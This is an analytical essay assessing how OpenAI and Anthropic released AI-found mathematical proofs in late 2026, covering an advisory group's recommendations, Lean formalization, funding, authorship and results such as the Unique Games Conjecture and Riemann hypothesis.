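OpenAI had only a week between the published recommendations and the release, which was too short to find a new host for 722 papers, though it could consult the group before then. OpenAI also mentions the group's advice separately from the public recommendations, so the members may have given it other advice in private. For instance, they could have accepted GitHub as a temporary host. Outsiders don't know what the members said privately, so they can compare the release only with the published text.

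The web addresses of four papers that Leech and colleagues discuss contain dates between 30 September and 7 October, so OpenAI was apparently still producing or revising manuscripts around the day of the release. Another two weeks would have helped OpenAI improve the papers. The group had asked companies to release results "as soon as possible", but also "as outlined in this document", so it wasn't telling OpenAI to publish before improving them.

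### Writing and citations

The papers' poor writing is the hardest shortfall to excuse. Nellore and colleagues were milder about it than Frank Calegari, but said the papers "can be difficult to understand and can have incomplete citations". They invited students, postdocs, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them, and asked for volunteers to review the work in each subject. AGMAI had said that companies should make such improvements themselves and not leave them "to mathematicians afterwards".

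OpenAI could have attempted a better version cheaply. By Leech and colleagues' estimate, it would have cost about $37,000 to $372,000 more to spend as much computing on rewriting and literature searches as on finding the proofs. This might not have produced good papers, given the habits that Henry Yuen and Melanie Matchett Wood had noticed in models' writing. But OpenAI doesn't say in its post how far it had tried to correct those habits, and it promises improvements only in future releases.

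The papers varied in quality. The paper on the zeta function describes the model's contribution as a way of making two existing methods compatible, so a reader can tell which part is new. But many papers evidently needed more work, and OpenAI had enough warning from the August complaints to know where to start.

### The repository

OpenAI's repository met some of the practical needs behind the group's advice. The company kept a public log of revisions and wrote procedures for revising papers and correcting citations.

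But OpenAI remained in charge of these procedures. If a mathematician complains, as Stephen Miller did in August, that a paper presents an old argument as the model's own, OpenAI decides whether to change the paper, even though the complaint is about OpenAI. A neutral repository could at least keep the complaint next to the paper, even if it didn't settle the dispute. OpenAI acknowledged this gap by saying it was still looking for alternatives that met the group's guidelines.

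The group had also asked companies not to use results as "marketing vehicles". OpenAI's October post was fairly restrained. It didn't mention the number of results, which had opened the September announcement, or describe any as historic. Any release on this scale is still good publicity for the company, even with a plain announcement.

### Prompts, reasoning and cost

OpenAI published prompts and summaries of reasoning for the same ten results, fewer than 3% of the 372. Leech and colleagues objected to calling the summaries "reasoning traces", because they are compressed accounts of the model's attempts. The group had asked for no more than a summary, so the form was acceptable, but OpenAI published summaries for too few results.

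It is particularly hard to see why OpenAI held back the other prompts. If almost every result came from one prompt to one agent, there were only a few hundred to publish, and readers could have used them to check the company's account of how little help the model had. A company might reasonably want to hide full chains of thought from its competitors, but that reason applies less to prompts, and OpenAI didn't give it.

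The average computing time is useful, but a mathematician can't tell from it whether a particular theorem took ten minutes or two days. It also appears to cover only the successful attempts, since OpenAI gave the figure for "the average result". If the failures took as long, all 4,000 attempts would have used 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results. The real figure could be higher or lower, because OpenAI might have let the model work longer on hard problems or stopped it early when it was making no progress.

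Publishing the number of attempts was a clear improvement on August. But the total doesn't show how many of the unsolved problems were as hard as the solved ones. If 3,000 of the 4,000 were much harder, the model solved 9% of all the problems but more than a third of those within its range.

### Formal proofs

The 42% figure for Lean proofs is a share of papers, not of problems. Signal Desk reports that OpenAI had formalized "300 top-line results out of 719 manuscripts", which is 41.7%. The share of papers whose main theorem a computer had checked is probably lower, at about 35%, or roughly 250 papers, because Kevin Buzzard counted about 38 papers whose code omits the main theorem.

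OpenAI still released a great deal of formal mathematics at once. The group had accepted that complete formalization might take too long, and OpenAI promised to add more. OpenAI also acknowledged that some papers had no Lean proof, but it did not make clear enough what the existing code proved.

### Paying for understanding

OpenAI's promise of workshops, conferences and special programmes directly addresses the second step of the group's advice. But in its 6 October post, OpenAI gave no amount and didn't say who would choose the events, a decision the group wanted outside institutions to make. OpenAI also said the events would concern "major results produced by AI", whereas a nonprofit free to choose the topic might decide that mathematicians would learn more from a year-long seminar on the older theory behind a result.

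By a rough calculation, having people learn the theorems would cost more than finding them with the model. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year in salary and other expenses, the 80 working years estimated earlier for learning all the papers would cost $8 million. Leech and colleagues' estimate implies that the computing for the 372 results cost at most about $372,000, leaving aside the unusual zeta result. Even if every one of the 4,000 attempts cost $1,000, the total would be $4 million.

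People won't need to study every paper so thoroughly, and many mathematicians will study the interesting ones without a grant. But Aaronson gives a good reason to pay for some of the work. He thinks mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all these results could use them for many other things, some of them practical. Knowing only that the results are true would be far less useful.

### The refusal to stop testing

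OpenAI rejected the group's first request, saying it wanted to put its best technology in scientists' hands and so had to "continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics and other sciences". A company does need to know what a model can do before releasing it, and mathematics is a good subject for such a test because a proof is either right or wrong.

This argument justifies some testing, but probably not on this scale. OpenAI could have learned a lot from problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published, as in First Proof. That would have left open problems for people to work on. Problems with unpublished solutions are scarce, and the hardest open problems may reveal abilities that easier ones don't, but a company can test a model on a sample of open problems rather than on 4,000.

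The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) was right that OpenAI had refused the request the group put first, but it went too far in accusing the company of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". OpenAI published its failure rate, supplied hundreds of formal proofs, admitted that some papers might be wrong and promised to fund the study of its results. Stopping on 29 September would also not have removed the 100 or more results OpenAI already had, and the group had written most of its recommendations for the case where such results already existed.

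OpenAI also said it was working to release the model. That would meet the request in another way, provided that mathematicians everywhere could afford to use it and the company didn't move its tests to a newer private model. In October, OpenAI made no promise about either.

The group's public reaction was milder than AHM's. The day after the release, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI had described it as "the beginning, not the completion". This fits their recommendations, under which a company still has duties after it publishes the papers. The group had not treated a large collection of unread proofs as finished mathematics, even if every proof was correct.

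## Have later results been checked and released differently?

OpenAI released its 722 papers on 6 October, leaving other people to find out which were right and what they meant. Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which they regard as normal for mathematics at the frontier. If each of these 17 proofs was in a separate paper, about 2% of the papers were affected. But an error count after four days depends heavily on how many people have checked the papers, and few had read more than a handful.

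Leech and colleagues say the release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in a ranking made by AI models, but when they wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard noted that mathematicians had still not run the standard tests on many of the Lean proofs (Torres, 2026, in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science).

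### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns systems of constraints on variables that each take one of *k* values. Each constraint links two variables, and any value of one allows exactly one value of the other. The conjecture is that for every small fraction ε there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to tell systems where you can satisfy all but a fraction ε of the constraints from systems where you can satisfy at most a fraction ε. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

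If all the constraints can be satisfied at once, finding a solution is easy. You guess the value of one variable, follow the constraints to the others, and try another value if you reach a contradiction. This method fails when a few constraints conflict with the rest, because you don't know which ones to ignore.

The conjecture is famous because it implies that many optimization problems are hard to approximate beyond a certain accuracy. In the Max Cut problem, for example, you split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

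Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked towards a proof for years. She read OpenAI's paper on the evening it came out and texted her reactions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who published them the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She also found many of the citations irrelevant, and said the paper named a lot of earlier work without explaining how it could be used here, given the theorems that seem to rule that out.

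She was also impressed. Proofs in this area usually replace each variable with a long, redundant code word, then test a few of its symbols to check that the answers are consistent. Moshkovitz did not recognise either of the familiar codes in this proof. The model had invented "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, although she still thought a proof with a more natural code might exist. The paper also proves the best possible hardness results for Max Cut and a large class of related problems without deriving them from the conjecture.

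These were first impressions from one evening, but few people were better qualified to give them. They also suggest that OpenAI could have done better. Moshkovitz asked Astra, OpenAI's public model, what one of the main components of the proof was meant to do, and it gave a reasonable answer by combining claims from across the paper. AGMAI had asked companies to have their models do this kind of work before publication.

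The paper has a Lean proof, so its poor writing doesn't put the theorem in doubt. But Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the October proofs so far, and that the race to understand them had just begun.

An earlier race to publish had already caused trouble. On 11 September, Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, received messages saying that OpenAI had a proof and might publish it any day. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own. OpenAI released its proof 25 days after Minzer received the messages. In the meantime, it announced that it had solved more than 100 problems, without saying which ones. A list of the problems, even without the proofs, would have helped specialists a good deal.

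### Three results with outside guides

OpenAI released its next results very differently. On 26 October it announced three results from its internal models and said outside experts, whom it called "shepherds", had advised it on how to handle each one. WATTBA's *OpenAI: eigen AI kraakte drie grote vraagstukken* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology site, describes the arrangements.

The first result is a proof of a conjecture about how waves focus, as light does behind a lens. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that, roughly, the strongest focusing can last only briefly. Mathematicians proved this for waves in a plane in 2019, and OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension. Two other famous conjectures, Kakeya's and Stein's, follow from it. The models finished the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. On an expert's advice, OpenAI put both online without waiting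 for a better explanation of the proof, so that researchers could write their own.

The second result disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns long lists of conditions, each involving at most three switches that can be on or off. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to find a setting that meets every condition must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Hundreds of papers relied on it to show that other problems are hard, so those papers now need rechecking. OpenAI formalized this proof too, but only part of the proof of the third result, which concerns theories of elementary particles. Groups of experts are guiding the work on the second and third results.

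OpenAI said that the experts had signed no confidentiality agreements and could speak freely and publish their conclusions. A shepherd who suspects that an argument comes from an older paper can therefore ask that paper's author. Members of AGMAI, by contrast, had accepted some confidentiality. OpenAI also said that it would claim no academic credit for the discoveries and that the groups would get credit for their own explanations.

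The experts work unpaid, though, and AGMAI had wanted companies to pay for human understanding. The three results also came from internal models, so OpenAI was still doing what the group had first asked it to stop doing. But three results, each with specialists to explain it, are much easier for mathematicians to absorb than 372. OpenAI admitted it didn't know which arrangement would work best and asked for comments.

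### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced on his website that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). His proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the statement to a family of related functions. OpenAI's October paper had only narrowed down where the zeros of the zeta function could lie.

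Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge had tried to produce a written version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted by Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

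Outsiders checked the proof within a day of its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four grounds, which follow questions that Buzzard had set out eight days earlier:

1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
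3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the hypothesis, and Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

The volunteers ran the last check on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis, not the generalised one. Nobody had tested any of OpenAI's releases so thoroughly in public. Mathlib's statement of the problem was older than the proof, so Alpöge could not have misstated it.

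The release followed the rest of AGMAI's advice much less well. The October papers were hard to read, but this release wasn't written up as a paper at all. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Aaronson (2026) predicted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that extracting the ideas would take years. Even a rough ten-page outline would help the people who try.

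Alpöge did explain how he and Claude found the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This took months, whereas OpenAI obtained most of its October results from single prompts. An account of which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude is probably more useful here than thousands of prompts. Torres mentions no published prompts or computing costs in a detailed digest of the release, and without the costs, nobody can judge how easily Anthropic could repeat the result.

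Alpöge also wrote that the timing of the announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. The release date apparently depended on more than the mathematics.

His announcement also prompted Ravi Vakil, a member of AGMAI, to post a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo the same day, a year earlier than planned. Masullo had written this attempted proof of the generalised hypothesis without AI, and the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. According to Torres, readers using AI models found problems in it and told Vakil within about eight hours. They were much faster than traditional referees, but Masullo lost the chance to fix the problems in private.

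### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December, twelve days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic posted a five-page proof that people could read. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators, the infinite-dimensional counterparts of matrices.

A square matrix of complex numbers always has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number. The line through that vector is an invariant subspace, meaning that the matrix maps it into itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable Hilbert space, the standard setting for quantum mechanics, also has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one.

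The Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described the release in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's own researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The paper lists Claude as its author.

| | Riemann hypothesis | Invariant subspace problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
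| Announced by | Levent Alpöge, on his own website | Anthropic |
| People who checked it | The Lean and Mathlib communities, the next day | Anthropic's researchers, before release |
| Formalized | Yes | Yes |
| Written proof | None | Five pages |
| Credit | Alpöge, "working with Claude" | Claude |

Under AGMAI's advice, the five-page proof can go through the usual preprints, peer review and talks if one of the researchers who confirmed it is willing to take responsibility for it. The Riemann proof falls under the group's separate rules for work that nobody understands. Anthropic's use of an internal model on the invariant subspace problem went against the group's first request.

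### Who signs a proof

By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Mathematicians and companies had still not agreed on who should get credit. The Leiden Declaration reserves credit for people, OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic names its model.

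Anthropic had done this since at least August, when it published its earlier result on the zeta function. Claude is that paper's author. According to a note, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result and "take responsibility for its communication". This is more informative than OpenAI's signature because readers know whom to ask. But the note credits Claude with both finding and verifying the argument, so the two mathematicians don't clearly vouch for the proof. By contrast, OpenAI had accepted responsibility for the correctness of its August results.

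Mathematicians also disagreed about disclosure. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should urgently require detailed statements of AI use. In his own statement, he lists what he used a model for, down to finding words whose definitions he remembered. Max Lieblich of the University of Washington objects that treating AI as something to disclose makes people ashamed of using it. He would credit a model as a coauthor for a substantial contribution and thank it for a smaller one.

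Lieblich's approach usefully describes who did what, but a coauthor normally also answers for the work, and a model can't do that once the company has retired it. A detailed statement can credit the model without creating this problem. In September, before any common rule existed, Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University looked for such statements by opening every new preprint in two subjects for a week, as he describes in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026). He also wanted to write politely to some of the authors about their duty to report their methods.

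### The group's influence

AGMAI's influence is most plausible in OpenAI's release of 26 October. Less than four weeks after the group said that mathematicians should lead the work of understanding AI results, OpenAI let outside experts decide how to present three results. It had not done this with its August results or with Navier–Stokes. The complaints about the 6 October papers may have mattered just as much. OpenAI also had the example of the unit-distance proof, which outside mathematicians had explained in May.

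The group's part in the funding is less clear. On 15 October the Simons Foundation, a charity that supports mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing money, tools and computing, and the foundation has an open call for proposals. Torres (2026) says in *No. 031* that the programme will pay for workshops on standards for evaluating AI, among other things. The arrangement closely resembles AGMAI's recommendation that existing nonprofits distribute the companies' money. The sum is nearly twice the rough estimate of $8 million for having people learn all the October papers, although the programme has wider aims.

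A foundation and two rival companies could hardly have arranged the programme in the 16 days after AGMAI published its advice. They had probably started earlier, perhaps with informal encouragement from some of the same mathematicians. Torres points out the awkward fact that the companies are helping to pay for the standards that will apply to their own tools.

Proof checking was already improving without AGMAI. Weeks before AGMAI existed, Anthropic reported that its August paper had a Lean proof that passed Comparator. The company also published an annotated record of agents' work, apparently from the same project, but left out the model's private reasoning. AGMAI later recommended similar practices, so it was partly asking other companies to do what Anthropic had already done.

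Formalization also became much faster. In early September Anthropic announced that its agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by 9 November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The startup Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. At that speed, whatever advisers recommend, a company has little reason to release a major proof without a Lean version, because a formal proof protects it from an embarrassing retraction.

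Competition pushed companies to publish sooner, often against the group's advice. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas that combine the entries of a square grid of numbers and differ only in some plus and minus signs. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly, but Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any power of the grid's size.

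Aaronson's (2026) *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* compares the two results. Anthropic proved that the number grows at least as fast as an exponential of (log *n*)^(4/3), and OpenAI proved the same with the smaller exponent 5/4. Both companies put their papers in their own GitHub repositories, seven weeks after OpenAI had said it was looking for a community-hosted alternative. Anthropic already had priority and the stronger bound, so OpenAI could have spent a few more weeks improving its paper, but it published within hours.
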